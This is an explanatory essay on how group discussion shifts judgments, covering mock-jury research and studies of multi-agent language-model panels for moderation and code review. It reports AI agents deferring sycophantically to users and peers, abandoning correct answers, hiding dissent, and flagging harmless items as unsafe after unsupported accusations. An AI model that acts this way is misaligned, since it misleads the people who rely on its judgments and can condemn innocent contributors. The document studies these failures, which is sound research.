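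Arguments are probably not the only reason people's views become more extreme in groups. Schkade and colleagues cite a 1978 experiment in which people's views became more extreme after they merely saw what others thought, with no discussion. Someone who favours the persuasive-arguments explanation could reply that seeing a person's position prompts others to think of reasons for it. *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* records a similar exchange. Two critics had proposed that people shift because they compare themselves with others, and that arguments make the shift easier. The researchers they criticised maintained that arguments alone were enough. The two explanations are hard to separate in an ordinary discussion because people reveal their positions by giving their reasons.

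Rhetorical asymmetry fits the jury data badly as a general account of punishment, because ratings of the escalator accident fell with discussion. They should have risen if arguments for severity always had the advantage. The advantage therefore seems limited to arguments about money, or about money from companies. *The Plaintiff Bias in Mock Civil Jury Decision Making* suggests one source for it, a norm of siding with the person who sues. The norm affected people's opinions when groups only discussed the case, but not when they had to decide it. This makes the norm harder to apply to the juries studied by Sunstein and colleagues, which did have to decide. The norm may explain why jurors become more sympathetic to plaintiffs as they talk, but it doesn't seem to explain why a jury's award ends up above the median.

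Repetition is a simpler process that can also make groups more extreme, even without any new argument. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) varied how often group members talked about an issue and how often they heard others talk about it. People who stated their own view repeatedly became more extreme, and the effect was stronger in groups whose members repeated one another's arguments. A jury could therefore grow harsher while repeating the same arguments, much as the reviewers of the false citations did.

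### Watching others punish

If seeing other people's positions is enough to change how people punish, a group could become harsher without any discussion. Son, Bhandari and FeldmanHall (2019), in *Crowdsourcing punishment*, tested this in five experiments with 399 people. Participants believed the other group members were real, but a computer generated them, so the researchers could choose exactly how many "peers" wanted to punish.

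In the first four experiments, participants played a game in which another player offered them an unfair share of $10, for example keeping $9 and giving them $1. The participant could accept the offer, raise their own payment to $9 while leaving the offender with $9, or swap the payments so that the offender got only $1. Raising and swapping earned the participant the same amount, so anyone who swapped was punishing the offender and not just recovering the money.

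Participants first made these choices alone, as a baseline, and then in groups of five, where the majority decided the outcome. In the first experiment, they saw the other four members' choices before making their own. They punished more often when more of their peers did, by up to 30 percentage points. In a later experiment without the option of accepting the offer, the difference reached 40 points.

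Reports of this result can make it seem larger than it is. Brown University's *Individuals are swayed by their peers, leading to more severe punishments* says that peers made people up to 40 percent more willing to punish. The 40 points are the difference between having no peers who punished and having four, not the difference between the average group and people deciding alone. The relationship was linear, so people punished less when fewer of their peers did. The experiments therefore provide strong evidence that people follow a group's preference about punishment, but little evidence that groups prefer harshness. If anything, victims began with a slight preference for compensation.

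Pressure to fit in can't easily explain the whole effect. In the second experiment, participants chose before their current peers did, so they could see only previous groups' choices. Their decisions still depended on how many people in an earlier group had punished an equally unfair offer, though this effect was much weaker than that of watching the current group in the first experiment (a coefficient of 0.28, compared with 1.06). Participants may have treated earlier groups' choices as information about what such an offer deserves.

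Son and colleagues also modeled participants' decisions, using both their choices and how long they took to make them. In the model, a person gathers evidence for each option until one side reaches a threshold, and a higher threshold means a more cautious decision. Thresholds were generally lower when most of the group agreed than when it was evenly split, as though people took less care when their vote mattered less. Each additional punisher also strengthened the evidence for punishment. It may be sensible for a juror to learn from others in this way, but not to stop thinking because the verdict looks settled.

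In the next experiment, participants acted as jurors, who decided on behalf of someone else and earned nothing from the choice. Peers shifted jurors' punishment by nearly 30 points, compared with 40 for victims in the matching experiment. Jurors also valued punishment more as the offer became more unfair, whereas victims responded to the group but not reliably to the size of the offence.

In the fifth experiment, however, jurors conformed more than victims, with a coefficient about twice as large (4.18 against 2.12). Participants read about assaults and thefts and rated the punishment each deserved from 0 to 100, after seeing whether four earlier participants had favoured mild or severe punishment. Son and colleagues suggest that people may respond differently to hypothetical choices, or to more serious offences. About 40% of the participants reported some suspicion about the set-up, although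 this made no detectable difference to the results. On this evidence, neither jurors nor victims reliably resist following the group.

When a few jurors conform, others could follow. If seven of twelve jurors want to convict, two of the others may give in, and a majority of nine is harder for the remaining three to resist. Son and colleagues raise this possibility but could not test it, because the invented peers in their study never responded to anyone. In *A Jury of One*, a survey of nearly 3,500 people who had served on real felony juries, over a third said they would have decided the case the other way if it had been up to them alone. Giving in may be common, but that figure doesn't show whether it favours defendants.

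### When groups become more lenient

In criminal mock juries, a faction that wants to acquit tends to win over more of the other jurors than an equally large faction that wants to convict. *Asymmetric influence in mock jury deliberation* pooled earlier experiments and found this leniency asymmetry in a variety of settings. It also reported two new experiments on four-person juries that began split two against two. Students and members of the public showed the asymmetry equally.

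The more informative of the two experiments varied the standard of proof. Some jurors could convict only if the evidence left no reasonable doubt, while others applied the civil standard, a preponderance of the evidence, and had to decide only which side was more likely to be right. Juries favoured acquittal under the reasonable-doubt standard but went either way about equally often under the civil one. Under the stricter standard, a juror who wants to acquit needs to raise just one doubt that the others can't dismiss, while a juror who wants to convict has to answer every doubt. This is also a rhetorical asymmetry, but it came from a legal instruction and helped the accused.

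The same experiment included people who wrote down arguments for each verdict in private and never joined a group. Their views didn't shift towards leniency, so thinking about the arguments was not enough to cause the shift. Something about the discussion itself mattered, perhaps hearing a new argument or facing someone who wouldn't change their mind.

The standard of proof can't explain every lenient jury. In *Majority and minority influence*, Hutson-Comeaux studied six-person mock juries that began a civil case split four to two. Their verdicts moved towards the side that thought the defendant was not liable. These juries were deciding whether the defendant was responsible, not how much it should pay. A group may well hesitate to blame someone and then, once it does, punish them more heavily than any of its members would have alone.

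The effect seems weaker outside the laboratory. Some studies of real juries found no leniency asymmetry, and some found one in the opposite direction. Kerr and MacCoun (2012), in *Is the Leniency Asymmetry Really Dead?*, argued that the way these studies coded their data would hide a leniency asymmetry. When they corrected for this in three of the studies, one appeared, though it was smaller than in mock juries. They think the evidence in real trials is usually more one-sided than in experiments, so the standard of proof affects fewer verdicts. Kerr and MacCoun had championed the leniency asymmetry for over twenty years, so it would help if other researchers made the same correction.

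*Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* describes an often-cited study of American trials in the 1950s, in which juries acquitted defendants whom the judge would have convicted much more often than they convicted defendants whom the judge would have acquitted. The study doesn't show that deliberation made the jurors lenient, because it compared them with judges, who may be stricter or understand reasonable doubt differently.

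The Scottish Government's *Scottish jury research* asked 863 people on 64 mock juries for their views before and after deliberation. Each jury watched a video of either a rape trial or an assault trial, with evidence that the researchers had made finely balanced. Support for a guilty verdict fell from 33% of jurors to 26% after deliberation. Support for "not guilty" stayed at 42%, so the net shift was to "not proven", a second kind of acquittal that Scottish juries could then return.

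This drop could reflect a push towards leniency or just the influence of the majority, since 51 of the 64 juries began with most members wanting to acquit. Among juries that had to be unanimous, 25 began with a majority for acquittal, and 24 of them acquitted. Six began with a majority for guilty, but only one convicted and the other five failed to agree. This suggests that majorities had less influence when they favoured conviction. But six juries is a small number, and the initial majorities for guilty may have been narrower, because only a third of all jurors favoured a guilty verdict.

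Jurors became more lenient on average only when their verdict had to be unanimous. In those juries, support for a guilty verdict fell from 33% before deliberation to 20% after it, while in juries that needed only a simple majority it stayed at 32%. The questionnaires asked what each juror personally thought the verdict should be, so the drop doesn't just reflect jurors going along in public. Even so, the researchers wonder how many of them had really changed their minds and how many had shifted to help the jury finish.

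### What sets the direction

Deliberation can make the same people harsher or more lenient, depending on what they are asked to do. Suppose six people hear that a company sold a heater with a faulty switch, which started a fire. If most of them think the company knew about the fault, and they have to agree on a punishment rating, they will probably settle on one above the median of their individual ratings. If most think it was an honest mistake, the agreed rating will probably be below the median. If they have to agree on a sum of money instead, it will probably be above the median in both cases, and it could exceed what any of them had in mind.

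Now suppose that they disagree about whether the company knew, three against three. Their views will probably move closer together as they hear the other side's reasons. Parkinson and Baddeley, in *Group Decision-Making*, likewise found that people in jury-like experiments tend to compromise. But they can't compromise on a yes-or-no verdict, so the standard of proof matters. In a criminal trial, the three who doubt the company's guilt have the advantage. Juries without a strong majority at the start generally acquit or fail to agree, according to the laboratory research that Devine, Olafson and colleagues (2004) set out to test in real trials in *Explaining Jury Verdicts*. If four or more of the six are on one side, that side usually wins.

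Human groups are more easily swayed toward condemnation than toward leniency when they set dollar awards, but not when they reach criminal verdicts. A test with simulated juries of language models could therefore find either result depending only on its instructions. Escalation is most likely when the members already agree that someone did wrong, must decide together how much to punish, and can choose any penalty. A panel of moderators who all think a contributor lied, and who can ban her for as long as they choose, meets all of these conditions.

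## Agreement among agents and why it need not make verdicts harsher

Some of the mock juries awarded more than any of their members had privately wanted. Agents that only average one another's ratings can't end up harsher than the harshest of them was at the start. Suppose four agents rate a violation 4, 5, 6 and 7, and each then moves to a weighted average of the ratings it has seen, including its own. No such average can exceed 7, so every rating in the next round is 7 or lower, and the same is true of every later round. If the agent at 7 stays there and the others keep moving towards it, the group settles at 7.

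So agents could adopt one another's positions without much escalation. Agreement alone would not explain why their verdicts keep moving over successive rounds.

### What averaging allows

Likewise, a stubborn agent at 4 can draw the whole group down to 4, but no lower. The median opening rating is 5.5, so averaging could shift severity by anywhere from −1.5 to +1.5, depending on which agents are stubborn.

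The Friedkin–Johnsen model, a standard model of how opinions spread, adds that people never quite let go of their first view. Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun (2026), in *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network*, use this rule:

new opinion = λ × opening opinion + (1 − λ) × weighted average of the others' current opinions

The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight an agent gives its opening opinion. Suppose four agents open at 4, 5, 6 and 7, with λ = 0.5, and each gives the other three equal weight. The others' opinions average 6 for the agent that opened at 4, so it moves to 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 6 = 5. The agent at 7 likewise moves down to 6. After many rounds the four settle at about 4.9, 5.3, 5.7 and 6.1. They are closer together than at the start, but their mean is still 5.5.

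The group can reach 8 only through something other than averaging. One agent might think of a new argument, or read another agent's review as an 8 when that agent meant a 7, much as people overestimate the anger in strangers' tweets.

Berjawi and colleagues compared the Friedkin–Johnsen model with language-model agents. Fifty copies of Llama 3.2, a small open model, discussed four policy topics for ten rounds on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). Most started at −1, 0 or 1 and could move one step per round. Up to ten others stayed at +2 whatever they read. With ten such extremists, the neutral agents moved 1.49 to 1.92 points towards them, depending on the topic, compared with 0.47 in the Friedkin–Johnsen model. The researchers infer that exchanging views in words makes a minority more influential than classical models suggest.

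The numerical result depends on λ, which was set at 0.5, so each agent always gave half the weight to its opening view and could never move far from it. If agents gave their opening views no weight, averaging alone would move them about 1.8 points in ten rounds, which is close to how far Llama moved. The experiment does show that a few agents that never compromise can pull a large group most of the way to their position. It can't show a group going past that position, because the scale ended there.

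The neutral agents' written justifications also grew more like the extremists' as the number of extremists rose, even in groups whose opinions had moved only moderately. A panel's reviews could therefore come to resemble those of its harshest member while its ratings shift less.

### How soon agents stop changing their minds

In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026), seven models from seven providers judged whether each of 600 pieces of code was correct. They first judged alone, then went through three rounds of debate. In each round, every model saw the other six verdicts, with up to 400 characters of reasoning for each, and decided again.

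Some judges gave replies that a program couldn't read as a verdict, so Shu compared the rounds on the 291 items with a full set of verdicts every time:

| | Verdicts changed since the round before | Unanimous panels |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | – | 39.5% |
| First debate round | 11.8% | 95.2% |
| Second | 0.7% | 98.6% |
| Third | 0.1% | 99.3% |

The last figure in the middle column represents two of 2,037 verdicts. The judges made nearly all their changes the first time they reconsidered.

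Harder cases might take longer. Of the items that dropped out in the first debate round, 31% had split the panel four to three at the start, compared with under 4% of the 291 that stayed, so the remaining items are the easier ones. However, most of the unreadable replies came from a single judge, and the pattern was the same when Shu removed that judge from the panel.

This early stop is evidence against a spiral driven by conformity alone. Conforming agents change their verdicts only when they disagree with the others, and those changes remove the disagreement. Once five moderators all say "ban", conforming no longer changes any verdict. The escalation therefore ends after one jump unless an agent proposes something harsher and the others follow.

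Results from yes-or-no verdicts, such as whether code is correct, are weaker evidence about penalties, because a penalty can be increased, for example from a one-week ban to a one-month ban. Berjawi and colleagues used a graded scale, and most of the change again came within about three rounds, before opinions levelled off. However, their agents were approaching a fixed point, and none had any reason to propose a position beyond it.

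The quick agreement barely improved accuracy. The majority was right on 91.8% of items before debate and 92.4% after it. Before debate, the panel made 24 errors, and at least one judge had dissented in 16 of them. By the third round it made 22 errors, all unanimous. Someone reviewing a ban after the debate would see a 5–0 vote, with no sign that two of the judges had started with doubts.

### Conformity, persuasion and second thoughts

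A judge that changes its verdict after a debate may have followed the crowd, been persuaded by a good argument, or changed its mind simply because it was asked again. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu et al., 2026) separated these possibilities. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions alone. On 1,040 questions where the copies disagreed, each answered again under three separate conditions, starting from the same first answer each time. In one it was only asked to reconsider, in another it saw the others' answers, and in the third it saw their answers and reasoning.

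Agents changed 37% of the 5,200 answers when they reconsidered them without seeing any peers' answers. Of the answers they kept, they switched 29.3% to a peer's answer after seeing the peers' answers without reasons. Hao and colleagues call this strict conformity, because nothing in the message except other agents' positions could account for it. Agents kept a further 487 answers under both of these conditions and switched to a peer's answer only when they could read the reasoning.

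Those last cases, in which the agent changed its answer when given reasons but not when shown only a vote, look most like persuasion, yet they were no more likely to be improvements. The agent went from wrong to right in 146 of them, from right to wrong in 166, and from one wrong answer to another in the rest. Strict conformity did slightly better, with 349 corrections and 295 new errors.

The share of answers that change without peers also varies by model, from 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74% for Qwen3-Plus on the same set of questions. An escalation experiment that lacked a control without peers would therefore find much more apparent influence in one model than in another, even if peers had the same effect on both.

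Shu ran similar controls on the code panel and attributes even less of the rise in unanimity to argument. When the judges reconsidered without any peers, unanimity rose 79.6% as much as in the full debate. Adding the peers' real verdicts, without reasons, raised that figure to 91.5%. The reasoning excerpts added the rest of the increase, 4.3 percentage points.

Shu also showed the judges random verdicts with stock justifications, which carried no information about the code. When judges changed their verdicts, 89.5% of the changes were towards the majority of the random verdicts, compared with 96.3% towards the majority in the real debate. Peers therefore had little effect on how many verdicts changed, but a large effect on the direction of the changes. One judge that had correctly spotted a bug switched to the majority's verdict and wrote, "The majority of reviewers correctly identified this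 as a correct implementation".

If moral verdicts behave the same way, discussion will move a panel towards the view most of its members already hold, whether harsh or lenient. This resembles the majority's influence in human juries, and it does not inherently favour harsher or more lenient verdicts.

Yao and colleagues measured the same tendency, which they call sycophancy between agents, in five-round debates. Their main measure is the disagreement collapse rate. Among debates in which agents start out disagreeing and at least one has the right answer, it is the share that don't end with everyone on the right answer. When two copies of Llama 3.3-70B debated common-sense questions, the rate was 86%. It was 49% with three copies, and 41% with two copies and a judge to choose between them.

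"Collapse" is a misleading name, though, because the measure also counts debates in which the agents never agree, even if one of them keeps the right answer for all five rounds. The 86% rate for pairs therefore doesn't show that all of those pairs gave in to a mistake.

Two other measures come closer to measuring sycophancy. One counts how often an agent abandons a right answer during a disagreement. The other is a score from 0 (independent reasoning) to 100 (pure echo), which a separate model assigns after reading the exchange. The correlation between the two was 0.90, and Yao and colleagues conclude that agents lose right answers mainly by echoing others. That is plausible, but the scoring model had instructions to look for answers that changed to match those of other agents, so the two measures partly record the same event.

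They then told agents how agreeable to be, on eight levels from "troublemaker" to "peacemaker". Two copies of Qwen3-32B did worst when both were peacemakers, at 82.0% correct, but their best combination reached only 83.9%. In other settings, some of the best teams mixed the two temperaments. On this evidence, telling a panel of moderators to be less agreeable may help, but not by much.

In Bertalanič and Fortuna's study of teams of ten small models, conformity was high even when each agent saw only two peers, and it grew when the team's first answers were more varied. In some configurations, agents adopted the most common answer up to 85.5% of the time.

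All these experiments support the premise that agents adopt one another's positions, at least on questions with answer keys. They also suggest that simply counting changed answers overstates the effect, since many of those agents would have changed their answers anyway.

### When agents keep their doubts to themselves

An agent may state the majority's answer in the discussion but give a different one when asked in private. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, built a mathematical model of how this affects a group choosing between a right and a wrong answer.

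In each round, an agent compares its private answer with the majority of the answers it can see. If they differ, it withholds its own answer and states the majority's with probability c, the withholding rate. An agent that withholds also adopts the majority's answer privately with probability a, the internalization rate. An agent that states its own answer may reconsider it. The probability of reconsidering rises with the disagreement it sees and reaches ρ when every agent it sees disagrees. An agent that reconsiders ends on the right answer with probability r.

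Suppose nearly all the agents start out wrong. The few that are right can win over the group only if they gain support faster than they lose it. They lose it when they withhold and then internalize the wrong answer, which happens at a rate of c × a. They gain it when they speak up, at a rate of 1 − c, and make others reconsider. But an agent that speaks up against a wrong majority also reconsiders, and may talk itself out of the right answer. For each right agent that speaks up, the gain from others is ρr and the loss is ρ(1 − r), which leaves a net correction rate of γ = ρ(2r − 1). The right minority grows if (1 − c)γ is greater than ca, or in other words if c is below a critical rate:

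c* = γ/(γ + a)

For example, with the invented values ρ = 0.5, r = 0.8 and a = 0.2, γ is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 and the critical rate is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.

- If agents withhold 40% of the time, correction adds 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 for every right agent and internalization removes 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. The right minority grows by roughly a tenth each round.
- If they withhold 80% of the time, correction adds 0.06 and internalization removes 0.16. The minority shrinks by about a tenth each round, and the group stays wrong.
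- If a rises to 0.6, the critical rate falls to 0.33. Withholding 40% of the time is now too much, although the agents speak up as often as in the first case.

The formula assumes that each agent sees at least three others, since with only one there is no majority to hide behind.

Mansuri and colleagues estimated these rates for nine models by asking each agent for its answer twice, once for the group and once in private. Agents withheld more dissent when told to value cohesion and less when told to be honest. Discussion generally helped less as a team's withholding rate rose further above its critical rate. This pattern was clear on two of three outside benchmarks. On the third, reconsidering made answers worse on balance, so the critical rate was zero.

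The researchers also set the withholding rate themselves in four models. Forcing agents always to withhold nearly removed the benefit of discussion. Forcing them never to withhold helped only GPT-4o-mini, whose public and private answers had differed. The other three already gave much the same answers in both settings, so withholding was not limiting their gains from discussion. Models that reason at length before answering tended to internalize the majority's answer, and turning off their reasoning made discussion more useful.

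The model fits moral cases only loosely. It assumes there is a right answer that agents tend to find when they reconsider, but there may be no right answer to how long a ban should be. It also has only two options, so it can't produce a penalty that no agent proposed. The effect of agents keeping quiet about their doubts does carry over. If the two reviewers who favoured a warning in the false-citations case say "ban" because the others did, nobody hears the case for a warning, and the two may come to believe what they said. But if the first three reviewers had favoured a warning, the same process would have protected the contributor.

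### Sycophancy sides with whoever is speaking

Models also defer to their users. Yao and colleagues cite work in which models shifted their stated opinions towards the user's apparent views, and they attribute this to training that rewards agreement. Bertalanič and Fortuna similarly explain that many developers adjust their models using people's ratings of answers, and that people tend to reward answers that agree with them.

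Sycophancy can make a model's moral verdicts harsher or more lenient, depending on the user's view. Suppose someone eats a flatmate's food. A sycophantic model will agree with the owner that this was wrong, but will also agree with the person who ate it that it was no big deal. Neither answer shows how serious the model would rate the act if a neutral party asked.

When agents review a contributor's conduct, a sycophantic agent will lean towards a ban after reading an angry reader's complaint, and away from one if it then reads the contributor's appeal. It will also agree with whichever fellow reviewer it is answering. Sycophancy therefore makes the group harsher only if accusers say more than defenders.

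A moderation case usually begins with a complaint, and the accused contributor may never get to speak, so the discussion often leans toward condemnation from the start. This lean comes from the procedure, and an experimenter can test for it by letting the defence speak first. Agents may also give an accusation more weight than an equally strong defence, but that is a separate question.

Some groups converge for reasons other than sycophancy. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) describes earlier simulations by Cau and colleagues in which agents drifted towards agreement because of an imbalance between accepting and rejecting what others said, and partly because of fallacious arguments. An agent that finds most arguments acceptable will move towards whichever side offers more of them, even if it isn't sycophantic.

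### Whether groups of agents polarize

Human groups that lean one way tend to move further that way when they talk. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* tried to reproduce this with agents, using the design of an experiment by Moscovici and Zavalloni. Four agents started with ratings of 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a scale from −3 to +3, discussed a question until they agreed, and then gave individual ratings again. Their mean starting rating was +1.5, so polarization would have moved them towards +3.

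Agreement among the agents did not make their verdicts harsher. The average shift of −0.09 points is too small to distinguish from no shift. In 21 of the 24 configurations, the group ended with a mean between 1 and 2, which looks like ordinary compromise.

The researchers also tried to polarize the agents with extra instructions. Agents told to say what they really thought instead of settling in the middle talked two and a half times as much but still ended up near the middle, so in this experiment at least, more discussion did not mean more extreme opinions. Instructions to favour new arguments or to care about the question did not reliably produce polarization either.

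The result depends on details that should not matter, such as the wording of the agents' profiles. One wording gave an average shift of −0.44, several times the overall figure. The experiment also always started with one agent already at the end of the scale, so it didn't test how agents that all begin at 2 would behave.

Agents in some simulations of social networks do polarize. In *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations*, Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues (2026) rebuilt a simulation by Wang and colleagues in which agents formed echo chambers, clusters whose members mostly hear views like their own. Polarization rose by 0.590 in the type of network that best matched the original, where it rose by 0.584. The pattern persisted when the researchers moved the agents to an imitation of Twitter where they could post, reply, repost and like.

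They then changed one part of the simulation at a time. Showing agents random or opposing views instead of similar ones greatly reduced polarization. Removing an agent's memory of its own past positions also reduced polarization and made its beliefs more changeable, so that memory had apparently kept them stable. Simplifying the agents' design weakened polarization too. When Qwen3.5-4B replaced GPT-4o-mini, beliefs still moved, but neighbours no longer ended up with similar views, so the echo chambers disappeared.

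The personality described in an agent's instructions also matters. Bin Tareaf ran 991 simulations of societies of a hundred agents, with a feed that favoured posts close to each agent's own opinion. Societies with varied personalities held a wider range of opinions than uniform ones, but their members were less divided into separate camps. The uniform societies were echo chambers in which everyone agreed, and their opinions were not moderate. This is a concern for any panel made up of copies of one reviewer. Making agents more open to new ideas raised polarization among disagreeable agents and lowered it among agreeable ones.

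The four simulations differ in nearly everything that could matter:

| | Who reads whom | What the agents bring | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Exploring Causal Mechanisms* | Four agents in one discussion | Opening ratings from neutral to extreme, all on one side | No average shift |
| Berjawi and colleagues | Fifty agents who all read one another | Moderate openings, plus up to ten fixed extremists | Shift towards the extremists |
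| Sarangi and colleagues | A network that mostly shows similar views | Memory of past views and exchanges | Echo chambers, weaker with simpler memory |
| Bin Tareaf | A hundred agents with a feed that favours similar views | Varied or uniform personalities | Varied societies disagree more but mix more |

The studies also use "polarization" in different senses. In the discussion among four agents, as in the jury experiments, it means a shift in the group's average. In the echo-chamber studies, it describes how far opinions spread across a population or how separate the camps are. A network can polarize in the second sense while its average stays the same, if one camp becomes harsher and the other more lenient by the same amount. An echo chamber among agents is therefore an example of escalating condemnation only if the harsh camp grows or gains control of the penalties.

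### When copies of one model share a leaning

In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how far the outcome of a discussion among agents depends on the model they share. They used 710 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing cases on which human judges had disagreed. The agents started with different facts about each case and were assigned positions for or against the person who posted it. They then discussed the case for three rounds. All the agents in a group ran on the same model, which was GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 or Qwen 3.5.

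Wan and colleagues also asked the model each question without a group discussion. The group's majority matched this answer in 66 to 76% of the moral cases, and in 59 to 75% of a second set about public issues in the news. They conclude that discussion often pulls agents back to what the model already favoured, even when the agents start on opposite sides.

This pull is real but moderate. With two possible answers, chance alone would produce a match half the time, and more often if the model and the group both usually gave the same verdict. The groups also departed from the model's answer in 24 to 34% of the moral cases. A match rate doesn't show which way the model leaned, so discussion could have made verdicts harsher, made them softer or left them unchanged.

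The simulation by Berjawi and colleagues offers some evidence of a prior's effect. In the runs with no extremists, averaging predicts no overall movement, yet the agents drifted 0.66 points towards supporting vaccine mandates, 0.78 towards stricter immigration policy and 0.77 towards strong action on climate change. They hardly moved on regulating AI. The researchers attribute the vaccine result to a leaning in the model. But all three drifts were towards "agree", so the model may just tend to agree with whatever statement it is given. In a test of condemnation, that habit would make the agents look harsh if the statement were "this contributor should be banned" and lenient if it were "this contributor should keep her account", so researchers should use both.

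Discussion also changed the information the agents drew on. By the third round, the groups in the study by Wan and colleagues no longer mentioned 22 to 72% of the facts that mattered most to the case. On the news topics, groups of GPT-4.1 agents lost 68% of these facts when they talked, but only 19% when they wrote for the same number of rounds without reading one another. The facts that remained were more general than those that were lost. In the false-citations case, "she cited the second edition instead of the first" might drop out while "she has cited false sources three times" remains. That loss would push the group towards a harsher verdict, which averaging can't do. This is only a possibility, because aggravating details can be lost as easily as excuses.

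Wan and colleagues also tested groups on uncontroversial moral cases that a single model had judged correctly when given all the facts. The groups got 19.2% of them wrong. The researchers attribute these errors to the missing facts, but some would probably have occurred anyway, because the test used cases the model got right the first time, and models often change a right answer when asked again.

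A group can also amplify a leaning that its members share. Suppose a model, asked many times about the same borderline case, chooses to ban the contributor 70% of the time and to issue a warning otherwise. If five copies answer independently and the majority decides, the probability of a ban rises from 70% to about 84%. If the minority then adopts the majority's verdict, the ban will also be unanimous. For a model that chooses a ban only 30% of the time, the same procedure lowers the probability to about 16%. Majority voting produces both shifts even if the agents never read each other's answers.

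## Whether agents yield more readily to accusation than to defence

A majority can pull a group towards harshness or leniency, depending on where its members start. But a group that starts lenient could still turn harsh if its agents gave in to accusations more often than to defences. The closest test comes from content moderation. Hu and Qu told models that other reviewers had called an item either safe or unsafe, and counted how often the models changed their verdicts to match. They found a large asymmetry, but it came mainly from two of their six models, and an experiment on blame found a much smaller one.

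### Six peers who give no reasons

All six models were open, so anyone can download and run them. Hu and Qu took 200 items from each of six datasets. Five of the datasets contain prompts, answers or conversations that may be harmful, and the sixth, Ethics, describes everyday conduct. In one Ethics item, someone finds a wallet in a park and returns it, and in another the finder keeps it.

Each model judged every item alone, then judged it again after reading a message from six invented peers. In the main condition, all six peers gave the wrong verdict. On three of the datasets, the researchers also ran a condition in which all six gave the right one. In the control condition, the peers abstained, so the model answered a second time without seeing any peer verdicts.

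The peers gave no reasons. All six models changed their verdicts about gutting a fish after reading only lines such as "My current choice is A", where A meant "unsafe". Across harmless items that models had rated 0 out of 10 for severity on their own, they switched to "unsafe" 85.7% of the time after reading the accusations.

The researchers compared each model's verdict in the control condition with its verdict when all six peers contradicted it. Verdicts of "safe" changed to "unsafe" 75.3% of the time, while verdicts of "unsafe" changed to "safe" 16.8% of the time. The gap was a little smaller for the everyday conduct in Ethics, where the rates were 68.1% and 16.8%.

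These averages hide large differences between the models:

| Model | Switched to "unsafe" | Switched to "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 18.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 99.4% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.1% | 95.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 10.5% | 17.2% |
| gemma-2-9B | 100% (24 cases) | 0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | no cases | 0% |

Only Llama and Mistral clearly yielded more to accusations. The smaller Qwen model followed its peers in either direction, and the larger one mostly ignored them. Gemma and OLMo had already called almost everything unsafe in the control condition, so they had few or no chances to switch to "unsafe". They never switched to "safe" either, and they account for 44% of the cases behind the 16.8% figure. Without them, the rates are about 75% for accusations and 30% for defences. For the two Qwen models alone, the rates are about 58% and 54%, which is almost no asymmetry.

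Severity ratings also rose for most models. After the accusations, Mistral rated harmless items 5.5 to 7.1 points higher than it did with silent peers, depending on the dataset. Llama and the two Qwen models rated them 0.3 to 3.4 points higher. Gemma's and OLMo's ratings mostly stayed level or fell, because they were already near the top of the scale. On three of the datasets, Gemma's average rating of harmless items rose from 0.6 when it answered alone to 7.6 with silent peers. This 7-point rise happened without any accusations, and it was almost as large as the biggest rise they caused.

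More accusers also had more effect. Across four of the models, one accuser raised the share of harmless items that switched to "unsafe" by about 12 points, and six raised it to 96%. The number may matter less in newer models, since *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* found that ten peers often had no more effect than five.

### Why a vote does not help

A site might hope to correct these errors by letting its moderators vote. Hu and Qu combined the six models into a panel that flags an item as unsafe if at least four of them do. The false-alarm rates on harmless items were:

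| | Average model | Panel of six |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 36.4% | 21.6% |
| With silent peers | 56.5% | 43.0% |
| With accusing peers | 87.5% | 100% |

Voting reduced false alarms in the first two conditions and increased them in the last. To see why, suppose that six judges each make a mistake with the same probability *p*, independently of one another. The probability that at least four of them are wrong is

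15*p*⁴(1 − *p*)² + 6*p*⁵(1 − *p*) + *p*⁶

With *p* = 0.565, the average rate with silent peers, this comes to about 47%, so the vote helps a little. With *p* = 0.875, it comes to about 97%. The panel makes more mistakes than its average member only when the judges are wrong more than roughly 65% of the time.

Hu and Qu predicted slightly different figures, 43.9% with silent peers and 100% with accusing ones, because they used each model's own error rate. The average alone doesn't determine how a panel will vote. For example, if five judges are always wrong and the sixth is wrong a quarter of the time, their average error rate is also 87.5%, but the panel is wrong every time. Similarly, most of the models here flagged nearly everything, and the resistant Qwen2.5-32B had only one vote.

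The same vote protected the panel well against false reassurance. When the peers wrongly called harmful items safe, the average model's rate of missed harms rose from 8.2% to 22.1%, but the panel's rose only from 6.3% to 7.7%. Few models followed such a message, so the others could outvote them. A panel like this would therefore readily condemn an innocent contributor whom other reviewers had accused, but their support for a guilty one would seldom lead it to clear her.

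### How a minority could take over

Unequal adoption could also let a harsh minority win over a lenient group. Suppose that a share *x* of agents condemns a contributor and the rest defend her. In each round, every agent reads one message from a randomly chosen agent, so the chance that the message is an accusation is *x*. Defenders who read an accusation adopt it with probability 0.753, and accusers who read a defence adopt it with probability 0.168. The new share of accusers is then

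*x*′ = *x* + *x*(1 − *x*)(0.753 − 0.168)

If a fifth of the agents condemn her at the start, the share rises to 0.29 after one round, 0.41 after two, and 0.56, a majority, after three. With equal adoption rates, the share would stay at 0.20 on average, however readily agents changed their minds.

This is an illustration, not a forecast, and it probably overstates how fast the spread would be. The adoption rates come from tests with six unanimous peers, whereas agents in the illustration read only one message at a time, and a single accuser had a much weaker effect. Without Gemma and OLMo, the rates are 75% and 30%, and the share reaches only 0.46 after three rounds. The formula also treats all agents alike, but a group with several copies of Qwen2.5-32B would have members that hardly ever change position.

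Real discussions also differ in that agents give reasons, see accusations and defences side by side, and may stop changing their minds after the first round. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, models that debated everyday disputes in parallel revised from 0.6% to 41% of their verdicts, depending on the model and its opponent. Even if the accusers take over, the formula describes how many agents condemn the contributor, not how severely.

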